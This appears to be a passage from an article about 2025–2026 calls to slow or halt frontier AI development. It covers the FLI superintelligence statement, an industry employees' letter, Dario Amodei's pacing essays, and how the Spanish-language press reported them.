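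In 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. Its statement has since gathered 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. The prohibition has no fixed time limit and would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and strong public support for doing so. This avoids Oliver's objection that six months is too short, but it also means the halt could last indefinitely.

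In 2026 the calls to slow down came from inside the industry. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 12 September Europa Press' *El CEO de Anthropic pide "bajar el ritmo" de desarrollo* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also wanted to slow down and had warned of losing control.

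The Spanish-language press covered Amodei's essay within days. On 13 September, Puel presented a Spanish translation in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (2026) and asked whether Amodei was changing doctrine. The Chilean newspaper El Mostrador called the appeal alarming in *El alarmante llamado del director de Anthropic para ralentizar el desarrollo* (2026) and summarised the plan as independent supervision of models during development, rules for the industry and worldwide regulation.

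Several headlines used *frenar*, to brake, which can mean either slowing down or stopping. *Dario Amodei pide moderar a evolución da IA* (2026), in the Galician technology magazine Código Cero, explained more clearly that Amodei did not want to halt development, only to limit its pace so that safety, alignment and evaluation could keep up. Reason Why's *Los líderes de la inteligencia artificial piden frenar su desarrollo* reported that Altman and Musk supported Amodei and that President Trump opposed a slowdown because of China. The worry about rivals remained three years later, but the heads of competing laboratories now said publicly that they wanted to slow down, as the institute had guessed in 2023.

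Górriz interviewed Santana at an event on 16 September, the same week as these reports, and published the interview in October. Santana's remark that people were not noticing where AI was heading is consistent with wanting to slow it down, but equally with wanting people to prepare for it at full speed. He has no known statement on Amodei's proposal.

Amodei set out the details in November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. He opposes a general pause, but announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. That delay commits no other company, whereas the 2023 signatories had asked every leading laboratory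 to stop together for at least six months, in a way that others could verify.
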